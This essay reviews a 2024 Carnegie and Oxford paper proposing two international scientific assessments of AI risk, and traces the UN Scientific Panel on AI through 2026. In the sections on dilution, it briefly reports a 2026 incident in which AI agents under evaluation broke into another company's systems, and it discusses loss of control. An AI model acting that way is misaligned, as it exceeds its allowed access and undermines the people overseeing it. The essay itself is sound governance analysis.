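# The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks: the 2024 Carnegie and Oxford paper

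## The paper and the situation it addressed in 2024

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, is a policy paper on how governments could share one scientific account of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published it in late August 2024. It recommends that the United Nations (UN) run a broad assessment of AI that governments help shape closely. A separate international body would publish a narrower annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and independent scientists would control its text. The two efforts would coordinate but not depend on each other. Until these arrangements exist, the assessment that the UK government started in 2023 may have to continue.

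Carnegie is a think tank on international affairs in Washington, and the Oxford initiative is a University of Oxford research group that studies how to govern AI. In July 2024 the two held a workshop for experts on AI and international relations. It took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The paper that followed lists 24 authors. Four worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which develops policy for the UN system. Others came from the RAND research organisation, the University of Cambridge, the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere. The paper includes a notice that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, and Carnegie takes no institutional position on policy questions.

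The paper is an informed proposal rather than a study. It doesn't report how many participants favoured each design, and because of the Chatham House rule, readers can't trace a judgement to the person who made it. The paper also praises the UK-led report, which one of its own authors, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, helped write.

### What a scientific assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a report that synthesises existing research for policymakers. Governments commission one so that states with different interests can at least argue from the same facts. Pouget and colleagues say that a shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, but they do not think it is enough by itself. For instance, scientists have produced robust findings about climate change in Antarctica, yet governments have been negotiating over marine protected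 areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* calls for an assessment that is policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. It should address the questions policymakers face without telling them what to do. A report that recommended particular laws would risk its scientific credibility and involve its writers in the political debates they are supposed to inform.

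They expect all this to be harder for AI than it has been for the climate, partly because AI is advancing so quickly. According to Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the most advanced language model in 2019 could not reliably write a coherent paragraph, but by May 2024 the leading models could hold long conversations, write short computer programs and score highly on university entrance exams. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known body of this kind, typically takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, so a single cycle could have missed all of this progress. Peer review is also too slow for much of the field, and researchers often publish important work without it.

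Nobody systematically collects or publishes information on what current AI systems can do and what effects they have. Companies hold much of this information, including the results of their own tests, figures on how people use their products, and harms they have observed. They have commercial reasons to guard it, so an assessment that relies on published research will tend to lag behind what the developers know.

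Forecasting is weak too. The experts behind the UK-led report could not agree on whether progress over the next few years would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and much of what governments want to know about future risk depends on the answer. The authors add that AI is more entangled than climate change in geopolitical tensions and national strategic interests. This seems to be a difference of degree, since climate findings also threaten powerful industries, but it directly affects whether governments can be trusted to edit the science.

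*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* defines "advanced AI" as general-purpose systems that perform strongly across many tasks, together with narrow systems that outperform humans at specific tasks. Its proposal excludes early warning about specific incidents. This is sensible, because a yearly synthesis of research is unsuited to telling governments about something that happened last week, but someone else would have to provide those warnings even if the plan were carried out in full.

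### The UK-led report in August 2024

The paper started from an assessment that was already half finished. In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a report on the state of the science. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) gave the job of chairing the work to Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award. The writers would review and summarise research on "frontier AI", the summit's name for the most capable general-purpose models, without making policy recommendations. The UK would provide the secretariat. The plan included some coordination with the UN from the beginning, since the same statement said the report should complement work there. It was also meant to complement work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and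 Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy states, and at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental research body dating from 2018.

The detailed rules came in February 2024, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Bengio had the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. Each country at the summit and the UN could nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. Members who still disagreed at the end could have their views printed in the report, but they could not block the text. The rules provided for two publications, both planned for 2024, and required the secretariat to explore options for anything after that.

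The interim report came out in May 2024, shortly before a second summit in Seoul. Seventy-five experts contributed, including panel members from 30 countries, the European Union (EU) and the UN. Bengio and the other contributors covered what general-purpose AI could do, how well researchers could test it and make it safer, and what risks it posed. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks such as job losses and market concentration. Where experts disagreed, they mostly described the disagreement without trying to resolve it. On loss of control, for example, they reported that experts broadly agreed existing systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk, but disagreed about how plausible it was for later systems.

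A full version was due before France's AI Action Summit in February 2025, when the initial mandate would run out. That is why the authors were writing about successors in August 2024.

Pouget and colleagues called the interim report the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. They also found four limits in it, which they regarded as inevitable compromises in a new and urgent project.

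The interim report dealt only with general-purpose AI and concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best models of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo. That left out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already affect societies on a large scale. Bengio gave lack of time as a reason for the choice, though the report's writers did draw on some evidence about narrow systems. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* defines advanced AI more broadly. A system that could do a single dangerous thing better than any human, and nothing else, would meet its definition but fall outside the interim report's stated scope.

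The interim report also concentrated on risks, although many countries and companies care as much or more about the benefits. As evidence, the paper cites a dissent by Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the general tone "excessively negative". The dissent supports this point only in part. Seoighe worried that the language might make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. In a second note, which the paper does not mention, Seoighe asked for more coverage of harms and remedies, not benefits. The note requested fuller treatment of AI's effects on education, information and democratic processes, and called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. In an interview before publication, Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*, Seoighe had also called the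 report crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate.

Participation was the next problem. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them high-income, and the UK wrote the procedures on its own. The panel did have members from low- and middle-income countries, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, but more than 160 UN member states had no nominee of their own. The authors list the chair's full editorial control under the same heading, which fits a little awkwardly with their proposal that independent academics keep editorial control of a yearly report. Their complaint makes most sense as an objection to a single government deciding who holds that control.

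The fourth limit was the interim report's range of sources. According to the paper, the report used only "high-quality" published work and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data or views from the public. Work could count as "high-quality" without peer review, and the criteria included original contribution, a clear account of methods, honest treatment of objections and influence among scientists.

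This criticism was partly out of date by the time the paper appeared. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio explained that the team had deliberately excluded input from the private sector, to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted only a very limited set of civil society organisations. He invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the full version, and the UK government's press release accompanying publication, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, repeated the invitation. The paper was still right that there was no way to handle confidential data. Companies could choose what to submit, but nobody had the power to demand the rest or a procedure for checking claims whose evidence had to stay secret.

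### The UN's draft plans

While the UK-led team worked on its full version, the UN was moving toward an assessment of its own. The idea had two sources. One was the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* describes it as 39 experts from 33 countries, serving in a personal capacity. Its interim report came out that December and proposed seven functions for international AI governance, including scanning the horizon for risks, according to the United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). *Access Alert*, a briefing on the interim report by the consultancy Access Partnership, highlighted its suggestion of an expert body modelled on the IPCC that would report as often as every six months, many times faster than the IPCC has ever worked.

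The other source, the Global Digital Compact, carried more weight because governments were negotiating it line by line. It was a draft agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states hoped to adopt at their Summit of the Future in September 2024. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* records that the June draft limited the proposed scientific panel to AI, whereas the previous draft had included other emerging technologies. The June draft also dropped the panel's proposed role in helping to develop common assessment methods, definitions and measures to reduce risk.

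The third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), followed in July. It committed states to establish an independent, multidisciplinary International Scientific Panel on AI within the UN, with balanced geographic representation. The panel would produce "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and draw on existing national, regional and international initiatives. The draft also proposed a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested groups, which the panel's work could inform.

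Pouget and colleagues summarise the proposal as a panel that would produce annual assessments of AI risks. The July draft, however, sets no interval and includes opportunities as well as risks. Both differences happen to favour the paper's recommendation of a UN report every few years that also covers benefits. The draft's reference to existing initiatives also gave the UN an opening to use the UK-led report, though the draft did not name it.

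The July draft left almost everything else open, including how many experts would sit on the panel, who would choose them, who would pay, and whether governments would have to approve what the panel wrote. It called for the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed and one from a developing country, to settle those terms through further negotiation.

The draft's sponsors had circulated it under a silence procedure, which gave delegates 72 hours to raise concerns, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). The EU and the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, were among those that raised concerns by 16 July, according to the blog post *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), and talks on the compact resumed. When the paper came out at the end of August, its authors expected the panel to remain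 in the final text and assumed that the UN should do something. They advised on what to ask of the panel before the governments concerned had begun to negotiate the details.

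## The case for two assessments instead of one

Pouget and colleagues say an ideal assessment would appear at least once a year, cover every important issue, draw on current data, meet a high scientific standard and win the support of governments around the world. They argue that these aims conflict too much for any organisation to meet them all in one process, but that two processes could divide the aims between them.

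### Scope, speed, rigour and legitimacy

A report that covered only advanced AI would imply that its risks should come first. Many governments worry more about missing the economic benefits, or about having no control over a technology that others own. Low-income countries often have these worries, but the authors also name China and France, which want to expand their own AI industries. If these governments feel that a report ignores their concerns, they may not act on its findings. A broader report would suit them better, but it would take longer to write and give governments more to dispute. The UK and the US, for example, might complain that the extra topics diluted the discussion of risk.

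Later events partly support this. In July 2026 the UN Panel, a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly had appointed in February, published a preliminary report with a broad remit. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that it emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. So the broad remit gave critics more to dispute. But Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the Panel, said at the United Nations briefing on the report that the members had written it in about a month and a half. A broad report can therefore be written quickly, at least when it is preliminary and no government has to approve it.

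To stay current, an assessment has to draw on unreviewed work and whatever data companies choose to share, so its writers have to do the checking themselves. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* concludes that this might take a sizeable group of highly competent scientists who are free to act independently. Such people are scarce outside the industry. By 2022, over 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry and under 20 percent stayed in academia, down from 42 percent in 2011, according to Pouget's *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (2024). Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that even the UN Panel has four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies.

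Governments could ignore a report even if excellent scientists wrote it. Pouget and colleagues think that governments accept findings more readily when their own officials have helped draft them, and that the process of reaching agreement has political value in itself. But officials also bring national interests to the drafting, which slows it and can weaken the findings. The danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, such as when writers assign probabilities to future scenarios. Pouget and colleagues mention an accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions to reach political compromise, but they don't say whether they think it is fair.

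People involved in the UN's work on AI disagree about whether political influence on scientists or their isolation from governments is the greater danger. Bengio, the UN Panel's other co-chair, told the July briefing that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, warns that scientists completely isolated from governments can produce findings that policymakers have no use for.

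The two-track approach addresses both warnings by involving governments closely in the UN report and keeping them out of drafting the independent one.

### One forecast on both tracks

A hypothetical example shows what each track would gain and lose. Its only real figure comes from a study cited in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The study found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

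Suppose that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, can already carry out a computer intrusion that would take a skilled person one working day, and researchers want to know when agents will manage one that takes 20 working days. The length of task that agents can complete would have to double about 4.3 times, which would take between 17 and 30 months if intrusions follow the same trend as other software tasks. Some experts reject this forecast because the tests had no active defenders and the trend could stall. One company's unpublished results point to the earlier date.

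The independent writers could start immediately and might spend two months checking the unreviewed studies. If the company insisted on confidentiality, they would have to leave its results out or describe them too vaguely for readers to check. Drafting and outside comments might take another six months. The report could give the range of 17 to 30 months, state the assumption behind it, and explain why some contributors disagreed. Governments would then have 9 to 22 months to prepare. But if the research appeared just after one edition's deadline, it would wait another year, and the total delay of 20 months would exceed the faster forecast of 17. No government would have agreed to the text, so any of them could dismiss it.

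On the UN track, governments would first spend perhaps six months agreeing on an outline. Some might want to exclude intrusions by states, much as the actual UN Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. The scientists would rely mainly on peer-reviewed studies, so the newest test results would arrive late or not at all. Drafting and review might take another two years. Governments would spend the last six months negotiating the summary, and might replace the range of dates with a statement that AI could increase the scale of cyberattacks but that evidence is limited. On this schedule, the process would take three years, much faster than the IPCC, but the summary would still appear six months after the last date in the forecast. However, governments that had accepted the statement would find it hard to disown.

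If both assessments were running, UN negotiators would already have the independent report's range. They could still leave it out, but everyone could see the omission.

The UN Panel has already worded a forecast like this one, without any government approving the text. Its executive summary gives the doubling rate and adds that, if the rate continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks, but it gives no date. Ressa said at the United Nations briefing that 40 scientists from different contexts "build toward the center", and described the result as the minimum on which they all agreed. So a large committee of independent scientists can lose precision too, and Pouget and colleagues probably blame politics too much for diluted findings. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the Panel to print competing views side by side and say how strong the evidence is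 for each.

### One organisation could publish both

Even if every premise is right, the argument only establishes a need for two processes with different rules. A single organisation could run both, publishing fast reports by experts and a slower one that governments negotiate.

One of the paper's core contributors later helped to design a similar system. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed one UN panel with four working groups, including one on AI capabilities and risks. Each group would produce a report, an update six months later, and occasional reports on urgent topics. The groups could release preliminary versions on their own authority. A committee of independent experts would combine their work into an annual report, which a council of 40 states could amend by a two-thirds vote. The UK's AI safety institute would help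 to lead the group on capabilities and risks, which would make it easier to merge the UK-backed report into the UN's work "if so desired".

The proposal shows that Robert Trager, who knew the 2024 argument well, thought one body could handle both speeds. He may still have favoured the two-track approach, since the UN had already decided to create a panel by then and the proposal was about how to organise it.

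Pouget and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that if the UN ran both reports, the one on advanced AI would risk losing its speed, focus and independence. The UN would have to spread its resources over many AI issues, and it had no secretariat with as much technical knowledge as the UK's institute.

The point about independence seems the strongest of these. The UN could hire more technical staff, but it would have more trouble protecting a budget or leadership shared by both reports from pressure by a government that disliked the annual one. If the bodies are separate, a dispute in one doesn't have to stop the other. This protection is only partial, since most candidate hosts for the independent report also depend on governments.

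The paper concedes that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option. It doesn't explain why, but the authors presumably expect that adding technical depth to a UN report would be easier than winning worldwide acceptance for anyone else's. The concession matters because money or political interest could easily run out before two permanent assessments exist.

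### The 2023 proposal for a single panel

The best-known plan for a single body came ten months before the paper. In October 2023, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. Eight days later Carnegie published a fuller outline, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Its seven authors included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's president at the time, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

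They argued that politicians were about to regulate AI without understanding it. A panel of computer scientists would regularly evaluate what AI could do, what risks it posed and when it might reach particular milestones. The panel would cover only safety and security, make no policy and do no primary research, which would keep it cheap and help it stay impartial. Companies would have one trusted place to send information, and the panel would protect their intellectual property. Over time it would also create shared expectations about what companies should disclose. Splitting the work could weaken those expectations, because companies would have to deal with two bodies and might give each less information.

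Suleyman and colleagues wanted little of the government involvement the IPCC is known for, so their panel resembles the independent half of the two-track approach. It avoids the conflict over scope by leaving other AI issues to other forums. The outline lists "achieving broad international buy-in" among the questions for further discussion. The 2023 plan is a good argument for a focused expert body, but it doesn't show that the same body could also do what Pouget and colleagues want from the UN.

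In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) raises a stronger objection to parallel bodies, based on the difference between gathering evidence and forming a consensus. Bommasani argues that parallel efforts are useful in most work, even when they overlap, but that they tend to fragment the collective view a consensus is meant to reach. Bommasani wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to form the consensus and the International AI Safety Report to remain a synthesis of evidence.

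The two-track approach can work if the independent report describes the evidence, including disagreements, and only the UN process declares what governments collectively accept. If both reports were presented as the scientific consensus but their wording differed, a government could quote whichever one suited it. Agreement between the two would be reassuring, but less so if the same people had written both.

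Some people are involved in both efforts, including Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. His dual role makes contradictions less likely but leaves both efforts dependent on his time and reputation. Such assessments also need many experts. Ninety-six worked on the first full International AI Safety Report, and the panel that Morse and colleagues designed would need 75 to 100.

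Duplication is easier to reduce, but some remains. According to its foreword, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is narrower than the previous edition, partly to complement the UN Panel, and now concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The UN Panel's preliminary report covers far more subjects, from agriculture to human rights, but its main topic is also general-purpose AI. The United Nations' *FAQ* describes the Panel as "distinct and complementary" to other efforts but doesn't name the International AI Safety Report.

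On balance, the case for two processes is convincing, but the case for two organisations rests mostly on having a second assessment if politics damages the first. That seems a good enough reason to keep an existing independent report, though a weaker one for starting a new report from scratch.

### Citations and influence

The most visible endorsement of the two-track argument came from Pouget, one of the paper's two lead authors. In a November 2024 article on OECD.AI, the OECD's site for AI policy, Pouget wrote that "a recent report" by Carnegie and the Oxford initiative offered "the beginnings of a solution". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also posted a link to the paper, but two of the paper's co-authors, Renan Araujo and Oliver Guest, worked there.

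Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), who are outside this circle, cited the paper in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals for AI treaties. They summarised its call for several complementary reports and presented both the UN's process and a continued International AI Safety Report as promising. They broadly agreed with the paper but did not test its argument against relying on a single panel.

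Later writing on the UN Panel rarely mentions the paper. Oweke discusses the same conflict between legitimacy and credibility without mentioning the paper. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* traces the Panel to the UN's High-level Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact, as does the UN's own account.

There is no public evidence that the paper changed what the UN or the UK did. The UN's plan for a panel predates the paper, and member states then chose an annual report by independent experts, which is not what the paper had recommended for the UN. The narrower scope of the 2026 safety report does fit the paper's advice, and two of the paper's authors, Scott Singer and Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to that edition and may have brought the idea with them. But the foreword attributes the change to "extensive consultation", and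 once the UN had a broad panel of its own, the report's organisers had an obvious reason to specialise even without the paper.

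## How much control governments should have over the UN assessment

The paper's first recommendation is for governments and scientists to write the UN assessment together. Pouget and colleagues envisioned a multi-year cycle and a report covering the benefits of AI and a wide range of its risks. Governments would negotiate the exact scope, though Pouget and colleagues suggest concentrating on issues that need international coordination and leaving out topics that other international bodies already handle. Several working groups could divide the subject to make the report as useful to countries with no AI industry as to those with a large one.

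The authors accept that this process would be slow and less scientifically independent, but they recommend it because they think the negotiation is politically valuable in itself. The officials who negotiate a summary also work in other international forums and on domestic policy, and they bring what they learned about the evidence and each other to that work. Pouget argues more bluntly in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that scientific independence on global issues is "often a recipe for political irrelevance".

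The IPCC's experience gives this some support. When governments and authors approve an IPCC summary, they agree on an official view of climate change. According to a working paper from SWP, a German research institute on international affairs, governments don't usually question that view later in the UN climate talks, which also run by consensus. But climate diplomats have had a treaty and a yearly conference since the 1990s. AI has no comparable treaty, so officials who had spent a week approving a summary of its risks would have fewer places to use it.

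### Three existing bodies

Pouget and colleagues take the IPCC as their main model. Governments agree on the outline of a report, and scientists then write it, relying mainly on peer-reviewed research. They work in groups on the physical climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on limiting climate change. The full report is very long, so the summary for policymakers matters most politically. Representatives of 195 governments must approve the summary line by line and by consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. The cycle is long, but governments can build the findings directly into national and international policy.

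*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* acknowledges that following the IPCC's model may be too ambitious for AI. Later bodies of this kind have not been as influential, the IPCC itself has become more politicised, and intergovernmental institutions are often gridlocked.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has a similar structure but more flexibility. Governments help decide the objectives and outline of each assessment, and working groups form and dissolve as topics require. The writers also draw on indigenous and local knowledge and on government and nonprofit reports that have not been peer reviewed. Oweke puts the assessment cycle at three years. Pouget and colleagues think the flexibility has made IPBES somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

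"The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks" also says that governments typically examine IPBES summaries in less detail than IPCC ones. That may be true in practice, but the formal difference is small, because IPBES's rules define approval of a summary as line-by-line discussion and agreement by consensus. The two bodies also differ less in the sources they allow than the paper implies, since the IPCC's procedures let authors use work that has not been peer-reviewed if they check its quality. IPBES mainly adds to the comparison evidence that government approval can fit into an assessment of about three years.

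Governments have the least control over the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. The committee reports directly to the General Assembly, which passes resolutions acknowledging its work. The Assembly chooses the committee's 31 member states, and each state names its own scientist. Governments therefore have more influence than the paper suggests when it describes the scientists as appointees of the General Assembly.

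Pouget and colleagues thought UNSCEAR's approach would work less well for AI, for three reasons. AI changes quickly, while radiation science is relatively stable. UNSCEAR does not address safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology, but AI is closely tied to economic and security interests. And a committee of 31 countries is too small for a subject that needs worldwide attention.

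The argument about stability seems to count against government control, because waiting for governments to approve a text does more harm in a fast-moving field. The paper's reply would probably be that the separate annual report provides the speed. The number of countries is a detail that the UN could change. The economic and security stakes are a better argument for government control, because governments have more reason to dispute findings that threaten their industries if they had no part in writing them.

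### The case for independent experts

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report in September 2024, about three weeks after the paper, and recommended a very different panel. Experts from many disciplines would serve on it in a personal capacity. They would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, as well as quarterly digests and occasional reports on new problems. Governments would discuss policy in a separate dialogue twice a year.

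This division lets a government oppose a policy without first having to weaken the science behind it. It also prevents delegations from trading a scientific finding for a concession on something else. The advisory body's plan was faster too, because nobody had to wait for governments to agree on a text.

UN member states included both the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted that month, according to The Global Observatory. Costa Rica and Spain then led what it calls an "arduous" negotiation over the terms. According to Morse and colleagues, the first draft, in March 2025, proposed an advisory committee of 40 people elected by the General Assembly and an expert committee of 20 appointed by the Secretary-General.

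Morse and colleagues wanted to put states on the advisory body instead of individuals. They pointed to the agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy, where councils of about 35 states oversee technical work. Under their proposal, any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote to the annual report, much as states attach reservations to treaties. Together with the two-thirds vote on amendments, this would have given governments real influence over a yearly report without giving any one a veto. Pouget and colleagues had treated close government involvement and a cycle of several years as going together.

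The negotiators did not take up the idea. Oweke, who took part for the developing countries, writes that these countries wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say over who sat on it. The wealthier countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Governments agreed much more widely on protecting the panel from large technology companies, and they also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money.

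The paper was right that many governments outside the wealthy group would want a connection to the assessment. But according to Oweke, even these governments asked for much less than line-by-line approval. The paper also expected a government role to be the main attraction of the UN process, and didn't anticipate that wealthy states would resist it so strongly.

### What the UN decided in August 2025

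The UN General Assembly adopted the final terms without a vote on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add thematic briefs. The resolution covers AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but excludes military uses. It contains no procedure for governments to approve or amend what the Panel writes.

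Political discussion takes place separately, in the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments and other interested groups. The Panel presents its annual report there. The Panel's co-chairs can also update the General Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

| | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists | The IPCC's elected scientific leaders, from nominations by governments and other organisations | An expert panel, mostly from government nominations | Each member state names its own | The General Assembly, from a list by the Secretary-General |
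| Who sets the questions | Governments | Governments | The committee, partly at governments' request | The Panel, within its mandate |
| Government role in the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Approval of the summary | Comments on drafts | No formal role |
| Timetable | Five to seven years | About three years | Yearly reports to the General Assembly, with longer studies | Yearly reports, with briefs in between |
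| Benefits of the technology | Not applicable | Not applicable | Excluded | Included |

Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that both critics and supporters have called the Panel an "IPCC for AI". The name fits the Panel's ambition but not its procedures, which are closest to those of UNSCEAR. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* considers UNSCEAR the less suitable model for AI, and governments have even less control over the Panel's text than over UNSCEAR's. The 2024 paper also says that UNSCEAR works partly because its science is stable and its remit avoids economic questions, and the Panel has neither advantage.

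Governments kept some control by other means. They chose the Panel's subject matter, and the General Assembly appoints its members. They also kept control of the money. In the resolution, they told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions for the rest. The Panel therefore depends on donors, and the United Nations report lists the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic organisation. None of these powers lets a government rewrite the Panel's text, but a government that dislikes the Panel's work can use them to put pressure on the Panel.

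Member states left the Panel's working methods almost entirely open. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, review and approval. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so its own leaders must write and apply the rules. Participants in a February 2026 discussion also asked for clear rules on authorship, review and decisions (*Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5*, 2026).

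### Speed

The Panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, its members met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. On 21 September they published their first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The IPCC or IPBES would be very unlikely to assess an event within the same season.

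This fits the paper's view that UN assessments are slow because governments negotiate them. It also weakens the paper's case for giving the UN only the slow half of the work, because the Panel has at least shown that a UN body can write about a technical incident while governments are still discussing it.

Because the Panel worked quickly, its publications were checked somewhat less thoroughly. The Panel described its July report as a baseline for "wider consultation with external experts", which meant much of that consultation was still to come. It released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs generally receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

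### Dilution

Pouget and colleagues warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the content on AI risks and lose the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The preliminary report is a fair test of the warning about dilution, because scientists controlled the text and the remit was very broad.

The report's main topic, general-purpose AI, includes chatbots in schools and clinics as well as the most capable systems. Three of the eight general findings deal mainly with advanced AI: capabilities that outpace measurement, the few companies that train frontier models, and AI agents. The other five cover uneven access and language coverage, countries' capacity to influence AI, the conditions for useful applications, the erosion of shared facts, and human rights. One of the seven chapters in the second half of the report covers both security and the environment. Loss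 of control is discussed in several short passages but has no chapter of its own.

That is much less than a specialised report would offer, but the language is not particularly soft. The executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". Bengio went a little further in the press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm on its own. The broad remit seems to have reduced the detail on advanced AI more than the seriousness of the message.

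The September brief then dealt only with loss of control. By the Panel's definition, people have lost control once they can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said the incident had combined three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

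Some critics would have welcomed further dilution of this content. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief presents a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They would have preferred it to focus on who built and deployed the system and on their legal liability. The Panel did discuss liability and insurance, and in its press release it called neglected cybersecurity basics the "default interpretation" of the incident. The disagreement is therefore largely about emphasis. A committee of governments would have had the same disagreement, and it would probably have lasted longer.

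*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related complaint, that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio thinks the Panel was trying to be neutral and ended up making a political choice. The criticism of the definition is fair, but elsewhere the Panel reported that 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

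Governments made the clearest cut to the assessment's content before the Panel existed, by excluding military AI from its mandate in the resolution. The July report therefore does not cover autonomous weapons, and the Panel also left out the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. Because of the mandate, the assessment still had some political limits after line-by-line approval was removed.

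### Legitimacy

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote. The US delegation objected that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed.

A majority of that size is respectable, but the United States matters more to AI than its one vote suggests. By the Panel's figures, it had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. The paper's design probably would not have won US support. The US objected to the UN's role in AI governance, and that role would have been larger if governments had negotiated the text there. Approval by consensus would also have let the US block the summary. The month before the vote, the US had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC, where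 it had helped to approve summaries for decades.

The Panel has done best on representation. Nearly half its members come from developing regions, according to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5*. The resolution allows no more than two members from any one country, and the United States and China each have two. This representation gives the Panel a different kind of legitimacy from the one Pouget and colleagues wanted, because the members do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything.

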